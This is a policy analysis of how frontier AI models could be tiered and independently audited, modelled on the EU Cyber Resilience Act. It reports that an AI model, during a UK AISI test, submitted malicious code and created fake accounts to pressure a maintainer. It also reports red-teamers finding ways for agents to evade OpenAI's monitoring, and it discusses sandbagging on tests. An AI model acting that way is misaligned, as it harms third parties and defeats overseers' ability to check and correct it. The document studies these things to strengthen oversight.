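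Under the CRA, a firewall maker that cannot find a notified body generally cannot sell its product. The Code instead lets a frontier developer that cannot find an evaluator release its model and explain why. This avoids a bottleneck, but the model may reach the public without any outside evaluation.

The AI Office gets some information before release. The signatory must finalise its safety framework, which describes its general approach to managing risk, at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and give the AI Office access within five business days of finalising it. The report on the model itself is due by the day of release. It must include the available reports from external evaluators or explain which exemption applied. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, as long as an interim version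 gives the reasons for releasing the model. The public may therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office receives the full report.

An external evaluator that finds a serious danger cannot block the release. The developer decides whether to release the model and must describe in its report whether and how the outside findings influenced that decision. The Code lets evaluators control the publication of their findings, subject to confidentiality agreements.

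Signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, unless the "similarly safe or safer" exemption applies. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

### Who has signed, and what the Commission can enforce

The code of practice had 26 signatories when the Commission published the first list in August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). The later list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Many of the others are smaller companies, and the safety and security chapter has no practical effect on signatories without a model in the systemic-risk category.

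Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list of signatories either. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared eight leading developers' external testing practices with each other and with the Code's requirements. Only four of the eight have signed the Code's safety chapter.

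Developers that have not signed still have the duties in Article 55, but they have not promised to use external evaluators. They may persuade the Commission that their internal tests are enough. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

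With these powers, the AI Office resembles a market surveillance authority more than a notified body. It can investigate a model when it has reason to, but the AI Act does not require it to examine each model before release. The threat of a later investigation may still make developers more careful beforehand.

### Three American state laws

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law, although members have introduced bills. Three states have passed their own:

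| Law | Takes effect | Role of independent assessors |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No compulsory independent audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 |

California's law is the only one in force. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though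 a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, but they can show whether earlier assessments missed a danger.

New York's law has the same revenue threshold. Developers above it will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. The state has already opened registration for these developers.

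The Illinois law goes further on outside checks. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer could still release a model and replace it with a better one between audits. An annual audit of a company is closer to the CRA's full quality assurance than to an examination of a single product. Under the CRA, however, the notified body must approve the manufacturer's quality system before the manufacturer can rely on it to sell anything.

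Of the three laws, California's therefore gives the public the most information at release, and Illinois's will involve outsiders the most. None of them requires an independent assessor to approve a model before release.

### Voluntary testing

Most outside testing before release happens by agreement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models but has no regulations to enforce. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter praise it for recruiting technical experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by hiring quickly and paying unusually well for government. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the US Department of Commerce. In August 2024, under an earlier name, it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Private evaluators include METR, a non-profit that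 tests what AI agents can do, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people.

Evaluators usually get limited access, information and time, and they follow no common procedure. The Frontier Model Forum noted that its members differ in why and how they use third parties, that assessors design their studies differently, and that there are no technical standards to make the work consistent. Two favourable reports on different models may therefore rest on very different tests.

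Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how much an outside check can establish. At the lower levels, an auditor relies more on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at AAL-1 and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-2, auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the organisation more broadly. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

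Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute unusual access to Claude Mythos 5, which the institute tested in July 2026 with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted, and published its analysis in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic published its own assessment the same month. The Code of Practice recommends testing without safeguards where appropriate, but this test affected people who had no part in it. Assessors of frontier models therefore need secure test facilities as well as access.

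The other case concerned a company's internal controls. Two researchers, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. They had deep access and found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models train by trial and error. METR published the results in October in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

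This was closer to an audit than to an ordinary evaluation, because the researchers examined the company's practices, which they could not have done from outside. It also took less time than the 20 business days that the Code describes as suitable for most model evaluations. But it did not assess whether a particular model was ready for release, and no law required OpenAI to allow it.

In both cases the assessor published findings that were uncomfortable for the developer. Outsiders can seldom tell how typical this is. According to Brundage and colleagues, published accounts of tests often include too little detail to show whether someone softened or withheld negative findings.

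## How could AI models be sorted into tiers?

The CRA sets a product's tier by its one core functionality, so a manufacturer planning a firewall knows the tier before writing any code. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot find its tier this way, because the only core functionality that fits such a model is doing what users ask, which may include writing advertisements, looking for flaws in banking software and explaining virology to a student.

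### Sorting by function

Lawmakers could put general-purpose models on the list as their own category. The CRA does this with operating systems, which also serve almost any purpose, and places them all in class I. That works because operating systems all carry much the same kind of risk, but general-purpose models differ far more. A small model that summarises emails would fall under the same entry as a model that can break into a corporate network, so either both would need an outside assessor or neither would.

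Sorting AI models into tiers by intended purpose would not help much, because a developer could truthfully market a model as a coding assistant even if it can also help someone plan a cyberattack.

Specialised models are easier to list. For example, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. The Act's duties on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines treat the ability to generate language as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but ESM3 generates proteins. *Annex XIII* of the Act mentions biological sequences among the things the Commission considers when it designates a model, but a model must count as general-purpose before it can be designated. A one-line CRA-style entry for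 "models that design biological sequences" would close this gap.

Experts disagree about how much such a model would help an attacker. Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk.

### Sorting by damage and dependence

The CRA's other criteria suit general-purpose models better. A product counts as important if someone who manipulated it could disrupt or damage many others, and a flaw in a popular model can affect every app that runs on it. Dependence, one of the tests for critical products, also applies to models. If hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on one model, its failure would disrupt them all at once. EU law already has a rough measure of such dependence, since the Commission presumes that a model has a high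 impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users there.

Dependence on a model builds up after release, but a pre-release audit requires assigning the model a tier before then. For a new version of an established model, the previous version's customers are a reasonable guide to future dependence, but a new company's first model has no such record.

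The gravest harms also don't require wide use. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks that grow with user numbers come mainly from bias, such as a political slant repeated in millions of ordinary conversations. It describes these risks as almost certainly materialising already but unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon needs only one account, and a model used only inside the developer's company has no customers at all. A large user base is therefore a good reason to put a model in a higher tier, but a model shouldn't be left out just because it has few users.

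### Classes borrowed from other product laws

The AI Act already sorts AI in regulated products by reusing the risk classes in the laws on machinery, toys, medical devices and other products. An AI system that serves as a safety component counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires a third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues tested this approach by matching every assessment procedure in those laws and the AI Act to the product categories that may use it.

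Researchers found that the classes borrowed from product laws miss risks specific to AI. Legislators mostly wrote these laws without AI in mind, so a product's class reflects its dangers without AI. If a manufacturer adds an AI safety component to a machine that never needed an outside assessor, the machine may become more dangerous while its class stays the same. The EU's new machinery regulation partly fixes this by requiring outside assessment wherever self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function. Most of the other laws have no such rule.

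Medical device law exempts most custom-made devices from third-party assessment, even in its higher risk classes, because it protects patients by other means. As a result, custom-made diagnostic software whose errors could kill a patient can fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category and all the requirements that come with it. Jacobs and colleagues think lawmakers probably did not intend this and call for an urgent correction.

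They wrote while the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act was still a proposal. A recital in the adopted version, the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), still describes the notion of a safety component as "crucial" for classification. The amending text on the website *AI Act Documents* also allows some of the Act's duties to be limited where a product law already gives equal or better protection, so the quality of the product laws matters more.

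A frontier tier based on the CRA's classes would have the same weakness, because those classes don't depend on a model's capability. AI models therefore need a separate criterion for deciding which ones belong in the tier.

### Five possible triggers

A threshold is a fixed value of a measured quantity, above which a model or company gets more scrutiny. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the choice of quantity as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. A poor compromise produces what Brundage and colleagues call false positives, where an audit is more burdensome than the real risk justifies, and false negatives, where a dangerous model or company gets too little scrutiny or none.

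**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service that does not represent the Commission's position, explain two ways to estimate it. One multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of the top speed that they actually reached. The other needs only the size of the model and its training data:

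C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) active at each step, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A fuller calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Both figures are above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's 10^26.

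Compute has three advantages as a trigger. Developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it against the hardware without learning how the model works, and it singles out the companies that spend the most. According to Erben and colleagues, it works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time.

But sorting by training compute ignores the compute used when a model runs. A model often performs better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses these methods. He found no duty tied to this extra compute in any of the threshold regimes he reviewed. One remedy would be to combine both kinds of compute in a single figure. *A Theory of Inference Compute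 Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of their logarithms but calls the measure imperfect. However, customers decide how long a model runs, so before release a developer could only guess how much compute running it would use.

Developers can also stay below a compute threshold on purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, list four methods: using a lot of computing power at run time, extensive fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), enlarging an existing model, and reusing one, for example through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. The rules for counting compute can create further gaps. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 operations, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, for practicality, although they admit that this could let a company hide some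 of its compute.

California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have covered copies of a listed model, including fine-tuned ones. It apparently would not have covered a new small model trained on the listed model's answers, because such a model is not a copy.

**Developer revenue** is the simplest trigger to check, because companies already keep accounts. The $500 million threshold in California and New York spares small firms, some of which might abandon a product if they had to pay for an audit. But revenue doesn't measure anything about the model, and a state-funded laboratory or a start-up with rich investors and few customers can train a frontier model. California therefore applies its heaviest duties only when both revenue and compute are high enough, which excludes a large company's minor models but still misses a dangerous model from a small company. A company might also try to avoid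 the threshold by putting its model in a separate firm with little revenue, unless the law counts the whole corporate group.

Sorting models by **user numbers** would identify those with the widest influence. Röttger and colleagues propose that every company offering a model above a certain scale report each month how many people sent the model more than a set number of requests. They would count both chat users and customers with programmatic access, since one such customer may run an app with a million users. They rejected public signs of popularity, such as downloads and social media mentions, partly because companies could easily inflate them.

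The proposal does not count people who run a model privately on their own computers, assuming they are too few to matter for a threshold in the millions. That seems reasonable for measuring bias across a society, but it is a serious gap for misuse, because no company can monitor those users. The proposal also counts users per model, so developers might keep each count low by releasing new versions often.

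**Closeness to the best models** measures capability itself. Brundage and colleagues use a one-year margin, so the threshold is in effect the best score of a year ago. It covers a cheap model that performs like an expensive one, and it rises without a new law. If progress slowed, fewer models would reach the threshold because it would be close to today's best score, while faster progress would bring more models in. Specialised models can fall outside the definition even when they are dangerous, so Brundage and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for particular risks. A developer could also avoid the threshold by training its model to do badly on the tests, a practice known as sandbagging.

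**Measured dangerous capabilities** are the criterion closest to an audit's purpose. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use them in their own safety frameworks, where crossing a capability threshold triggers stronger security and deployment controls. A regulator could similarly put a model in the top tier if, for example, it gave a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The trigger would apply to models of any size, price or purpose. But measuring capabilities takes much more work than applying the other criteria, misses whatever the testers fail to find, and is open to sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests).

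Sorting models by test results is circular, because the tier is supposed to determine how thoroughly outsiders test a model, but the right tier can't be known until the model has been thoroughly tested. The CRA avoids this problem because it sorts products by function, which is plain from their design.

### Four invented models

The table below applies these triggers to four invented models that are ready for release:

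- A large company's closed model is the best in the world. It can help with both cyberattacks and biological weapons.
- A start-up trained a cheap small model on the leading model's answers. It is five months behind and good at cyberattacks.
- A mid-sized company plans to publish an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. It is four months behind and also good at cyberattacks.
- A university spin-off built a small model that designs proteins and cannot hold a conversation. It could help an expert to make a pathogen more dangerous.

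| Trigger | Leading closed model | Cheap derived model | Open-weight model | Biology model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 training operations (EU) | Yes: 3 × 10^26 | No: 2 × 10^24 | Yes: 8 × 10^25 | No: 10^24 |
| More than 10^26 training operations (California) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Developer revenue above $500 million | Yes: $20 billion | No: $30 million | No: $200 million | No: $5 million |
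| More than 1 million monthly users | After release; predictable from the last version | Perhaps, after release | Hard to tell: many run their own copies | No: 2,000 |
| At most a year behind the best | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: fails general tests |
| Dangerous capability found in tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four models in the table are dangerous by design, so it can show only false negatives. California's compute threshold and the revenue threshold each miss three of the four, while the EU's compute threshold misses the derived model and the biology model. Only direct tests catch the biology model, and nobody would run them unless something else drew attention to it first.

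False positives are easier to find among real models. Erben and colleagues think the EU's threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their projections for the number of models above it between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000. Each unnecessary assessment takes up scarce staff time. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Brundage and colleagues add that a threshold that creates sudden demand for audits may encourage auditors to "churn out" poor ones.

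### How fast a fixed threshold ages

Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, which is tenfold in about a year and a half. They recommend raising the EU compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, but if this growth continues, the new threshold would be as outdated after 18 months as the old one is now.

Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more ordinary models while missing more and more capable ones. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that returns to extra computing power diminish, so models built on small budgets may eventually come close to the frontier, and limits on compute would then no longer confine powerful AI to a few developers.

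Erben and colleagues also expect that capabilities first seen in the largest models will need less compute over time. They would try other regulatory tools first and lower the threshold only as a last resort, because lowering it could bring in many older models.

Frequent reviews would help, and Erben and colleagues suggest two a year. Training compute can double in six months, so each new figure would have to allow for that growth, and a sudden breakthrough in training methods could still make it outdated. The CRA's process for adding a class I category is much slower, taking at least 14 months. At the same rate, training compute would grow at least fivefold in that time.

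EU lawmakers expected the threshold to become outdated, and a recital of the EU AI Act calls for adjusting it as algorithms and hardware improve and for supplementing it with benchmarks. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2026), even though experts and national governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10^26 figure used in American policy as meant to rise over time, so that it affects only a few frontier systems. A rule that raises the threshold automatically would be more reliable than an intention to raise it.

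### A provisional tier and a screening test

Sorting each model twice, first by facts available before training and then by a short test of the finished model, avoids this circularity. Ansari similarly considers compute thresholds useful for a first screening but insufficient as a system of oversight.

The provisional tier would depend on what the developer already knows when it commits its computing resources, shortly before training. A model would start in the upper tier if it met any of these conditions:

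- Its training compute is at least a tenth of the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues discuss this moving threshold as one option. They warn that it makes planning harder for developers and that leading companies could influence it through what they disclose.
- It learns from biological sequences, or from other data on a short list of sensitive types. This is the part of the CRA's method that transfers directly.
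- It derives from a model already in the upper tier, whether through fine-tuning or distillation.

Other models would start in the lower tier. Those above a low floor of training compute would still take the screening test, to check whether they belong in a higher tier. The floor could be 10^23 operations, which the Commission's guidelines already use as one sign of a general-purpose model.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren designed a suitable test for the Commission's research service in 2025. They chose benchmarks in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, and suggest that each should cost no more than about $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days. A model that does poorly on individual benchmarks drops out early, so weak models don't have to take them all. For the rest, a formula combines the results:

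Score = sum of wᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

For each benchmark i, x is the model's result, m is the average across a large group of models, and s adjusts for how widely their results vary. The weight w comes from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of results on which models differ most. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret that combination as general capability. A model has "high-impact capabilities" if it scores at least as well as a reference model the authority has chosen.

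They used GPT-4o as an example reference model, and many of today's cheap models would outscore it. In 2025 they also suspected that one of their programming benchmarks had become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. For reasons like these, they recommend updating the benchmarks and the reference model every six months.

A general score would also miss the biology model, which cannot answer questions in English. The screening would need short tests for particular dangers, especially biology and cyberattacks, and a high result on any one of them should be enough to move a model up a tier. Testers should let the model reason for as long, and make as many attempts, as a determined attacker could pay for. Otherwise the screening, like the compute threshold, would miss abilities that a model gains from extra computing at run time.

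Sandbagging is the main threat to this step because a developer that runs the test itself gains from a low score. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the authority could keep some test questions secret. The authority could also repeat the test on a sample of models and on every model whose developer asks to leave the upper tier.

Parts of this procedure already exist in EU law. The compute threshold acts as a provisional trigger, the Commission can designate a model that falls below it, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk. But the developer may have to make that argument before the model exists, when, as Erben and colleagues note, it can do little more than compare its plans with existing models. A screening test after training would give both sides better evidence. Another remedy for false positives, suggested by Brundage and colleagues, is to let technically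 skilled regulators grant exemptions quickly.

A false positive wastes money and time, but a false negative could put a dangerous model into public use, and if its weights are open, nobody can recall the copies. A model with unclear results should therefore stay in the upper tier. The CRA's exception for open-source software would fit poorly here because it relaxes the assessment for the products that are hardest to withdraw.

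Of the four invented models, the leading closed model and the open-weight model would start in the upper tier because of their compute, and the biology model because of its data. All three would stay there after the test. The cheap derived model would also start there if the start-up declared where its training data came from. If the start-up didn't, the model would start in the lower tier and move up because of its results in the cyberattack test. An ageing model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would start in the upper tier, score well below the reference model, show no special danger and move down before anyone paid for a full audit.

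## What would an assessor examine, and when would a certificate lapse?

Audit rules for upper-tier models would have to specify what the outside assessor examines and how long the result stays valid. Under the CRA, both depend on whether the manufacturer chooses type examination, which concentrates on a product, or full quality assurance, which concentrates on the company's methods.

### Examining the product

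The European Union sets out both routes in Annex VIII of the CRA. A type examination begins with module B:

1. The manufacturer applies to a single notified body and declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another.
2. It submits a technical file with a risk analysis, a description of the design and an account of how the company deals with vulnerabilities. Where necessary, it adds test results from its own laboratory or one working on its behalf.
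3. The notified body studies the file and examines specimens of one or more critical parts of the product, to check that they match it.
4. It runs tests or commissions them. If the manufacturer followed a harmonised standard, the tests check whether it did so correctly. If it did not, they check whether its own solution meets the essential requirement.
5. The notified body writes a report. It then issues a certificate, which can carry conditions, or refuses one and gives detailed reasons.

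Under module C, the manufacturer then makes sure every copy matches the approved type, affixes the CE mark and signs the declaration of conformity.

The notified body still has duties after it issues the certificate. The manufacturer must report all modifications that may affect compliance or the certificate's conditions, and these need additional approval. The notified body must also periodically audit how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities and keep up with the state of the art. For example, if researchers broke an encryption method the product relies on, the notified body would have to decide whether to investigate, even though the product hadn't changed.

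A notified body that refuses or withdraws a certificate must inform the other notified bodies, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to get one from another body after a failure. The public learns much less because, apart from its duties to the notifying authority, the notified body may release its report only with the manufacturer's agreement.

### Examining the company

Under full quality assurance, the manufacturer submits the technical file for one model in each product category, along with a written description of its quality system. The description covers management's powers and responsibilities, the design methods, how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities, and the tests it runs before, during and after production. It also covers records such as test data and staff qualifications.

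The notified body then sends an audit team, which must include someone experienced in assessing the technology concerned. The team visits the manufacturer's premises, if it has any, and uses the sample file to judge whether the manufacturer can identify which requirements apply and carry out the necessary tests. Once the notified body has approved the system, the manufacturer can release products under it on its own declaration, without an outside examination of each one.

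The notified body then audits the manufacturer periodically, though the annex does not specify how often. It must have access to the sites where the manufacturer designs, develops and tests its products, and to the relevant records. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about any intended change to the quality system, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a reassessment.

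Under module H of the European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), the general template for EU product laws, notified bodies can make unannounced visits and test products on the spot to check that the quality system works. The CRA's version of module H omits this power, and nothing else in Annex VIII provides it. A law for frontier AI should probably restore it, because a developer that knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them.

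### One release, two routes

Suppose a fictional developer, Alder, finishes training a model called Heron at the end of February and plans to release it on 1 April.

In its file for a type examination, Alder would describe how it trained Heron, which dangers it foresees and what its own tests showed. The specimen would be the finished model. Module C would be almost trivial for the model itself, and would work better than it does for bicycle helmets, because copies of a digital file can be identical. Alder could use a cryptographic fingerprint to show that the model it serves in April is the one the notified body tested in March.

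But people use the model with a system prompt, filters that block dangerous requests and tools such as web search, and Alder may change any of these every week. A certificate for the model alone would give little information about the safety of the service, while one for the whole service would need constant additions.

The schedule is also tight. Twenty business days of testing, which is enough for most evaluations under the Code of Practice, would take up nearly all of March. If the notified body found that Heron gave useful advice on nerve agents, Alder would have to retrain it, and the specimen would no longer match the product. The notified body would then have to repeat some of its tests in the last days before the launch. With no harmonised standard to limit how much help the model may give, the notified body would also have to set that limit itself.

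Under full quality assurance, Alder could apply a year earlier. The notified body would examine who decides on a release, whether safety staff can delay it, which tests Alder runs at each stage and how it responds to reports of misuse. Alder could then release Heron on schedule and adjust its filters without further approval, as long as it followed the approved procedures. The audit could also find problems that no test of Heron would reveal, such as the unmonitored training runs that researchers found at OpenAI in 2026.

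This route's weakness is that no outsider would have examined Heron. If the model had a dangerous ability that Alder's procedures did not test for, Alder could release it even though its quality system met every requirement. That may be a reasonable risk for a company that sells twenty similar routers a year, but a new frontier model can differ from its predecessor in ways its developer did not predict.

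The 2008 template includes an option that the CRA does not, module H1, in which the notified body approves and monitors the quality system and also examines the product's design and issues a certificate for it. This would suit Heron better than either of the CRA's routes, because the assessors would already know Alder's staff, records and test methods when the finished model arrived, and could spend March on the model.

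### Why audit the whole developer

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look beyond a single model. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the risk that the company poses. Heron could pass its tests, and Alder could still be a danger for any of four reasons:

- Alder may run riskier systems that nobody audited, such as a version with weaker filters for one customer or an internal tool with wider permissions.
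- It may change Heron's set-up after the audit, for example by relaxing a filter or connecting a new source of data.
- Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help to carry it out when other software links many small tasks into a long project.
- Alder may protect its public service well but store the model carelessly. A thief who copied Heron's weights could run it without any of Alder's safeguards.

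The last danger is real, since at least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen. A law modelled closely on the CRA would largely miss that danger, because the CRA doesn't cover the company's wider networks.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware matters partly because chips that the company cannot account for may point to an undeclared training run. Examining governance helps auditors judge the rest of the evidence. For example, an internal risk report deserves more trust if its writers were free to recommend a delay.

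The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and harms that emerge from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. This is only modest support, because past incidents cannot show whether the list covers dangers that have not yet occurred.

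Auditors conducting a company-wide audit could spend months on policies and organisation charts without finding out that the newest model can sabotage a power grid. Brundage and colleagues accept that the broad view is hard to achieve in practice, and they include tests of individual models in it. They show that such tests are not enough, but not that a good organisation can replace them.

### Four levels of assurance

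Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state its assurance level. The feasibility column gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface, its written reasoning, a switch for safety filters, a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Achievable; early pilots done |
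| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | Some of the model's internals, all safeguards removable, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, training data, internal safety communications, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
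| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Very little | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels depended on large investments beginning soon. The cost estimates are also rough, at $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year above that.

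The levels differ most in the kind of wrongdoing they can reveal. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that Heron can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Heron could still have an ability that takes more skill to bring out, or Alder could have a second model it never mentioned. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of Alder's tests and check whether Alder followed its release procedure. The auditor could then catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but would probably miss a determined fraud. AAL-3 should detect most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases where even a very suspicious party must be able to rely on the result, such as a safety agreement between the United States and China.

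A type examination resembles AAL-1 in its focus on one product, although a notified body does test the manufacturer's claims. Full quality assurance has some of the breadth of AAL-2. Neither procedure gives the assessor much ability to expose a company that tries to deceive it. This may be acceptable for password managers, which other experts can buy and take apart, but outsiders can't do the same with a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

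The 2026 test of OpenAI's internal monitoring involved access as deep as at AAL-2, but it was short and covered one set of controls, so it does not fit neatly into one level. Brundage and colleagues count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at AAL-1.

They would also have auditors choose their own measures instead of only confirming the ones the company prefers. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Reports would follow a standard structure and give the scope, assurance level and reasoning. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full text, while the public could get a redacted version. The public would therefore learn more than under the CRA, where the manufacturer can keep the whole report confidential.

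### Access without leaks

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier models at the end of 2025 had only black-box access, meaning they could send requests and read the answers, as ordinary users can. White-box access lets evaluators examine the model itself, including its weights and its internal activity as it runs. Gray-box access lies in between.

Auditors need both the normal version of a model and one without safeguards, because the safeguards are part of what they check. An auditor who compared the two could tell Alder whether Heron is harmless on its own or only because of its safeguards, which matters a great deal if Alder ever plans to publish the weights.

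Internal records show what the company knew and when. They include incident reports, risk assessments, meeting notes and logs of who approved what. Interviews can show whether people follow the written procedures. For example, if Alder's policy lets the head of safety postpone a launch, an auditor could ask whether anyone has ever done so and what happened next.

Besides leaks, developers have to worry that an auditor who works for several rivals might carry information from one to another. Privacy law and export controls limit what some auditors may see. Brundage and colleagues suggest protections that other industries already use:

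- Auditors can work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices that the developer supplies.
- The audit firm can divide the work, so that only a few people see the most sensitive material.
- A "clean team", which companies use when they negotiate a merger, can study confidential information while staying out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.
- Contracts and professional penalties can punish auditors who misuse what they learn.

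Alder and the auditor each need to keep material from the other. If Alder could see the auditor's questions, it could train Heron to answer them well. One technical solution is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that shields the data inside it from the rest of the machine. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to keep both the evaluator's and the developer's material private. The trials used only small systems that were not in production, so they do not show that the method can handle a frontier model.

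A developer may still withhold evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that if the developer does not adequately justify this, the auditor should assume the worst about the missing evidence, as financial auditors do, and that someone independent should settle disputes quickly. A notified body under the CRA is in a stronger position because it can refuse the certificate if the file does not show that the product complies.

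### Rules for changes

A substantial modification reopens the assessment. The CRA defines this as a change made after the product goes on the market that affects compliance with the essential requirements or alters the purpose for which the product was assessed. According to the recitals, a software update counts if it changes the purpose in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, changes the nature of the hazard, or raises the level of risk. A security fix that only lowers the risk does not count, and adding a menu language generally does not either. New features often count because they tend to give attackers more ways in.

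A substantially modified product is legally a new product and needs a fresh assessment. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm summary, explains that under the Commission's July 2026 guidance, the manufacturer need not repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that the change does not affect. If another company makes the change, that company takes on the manufacturer's duties.

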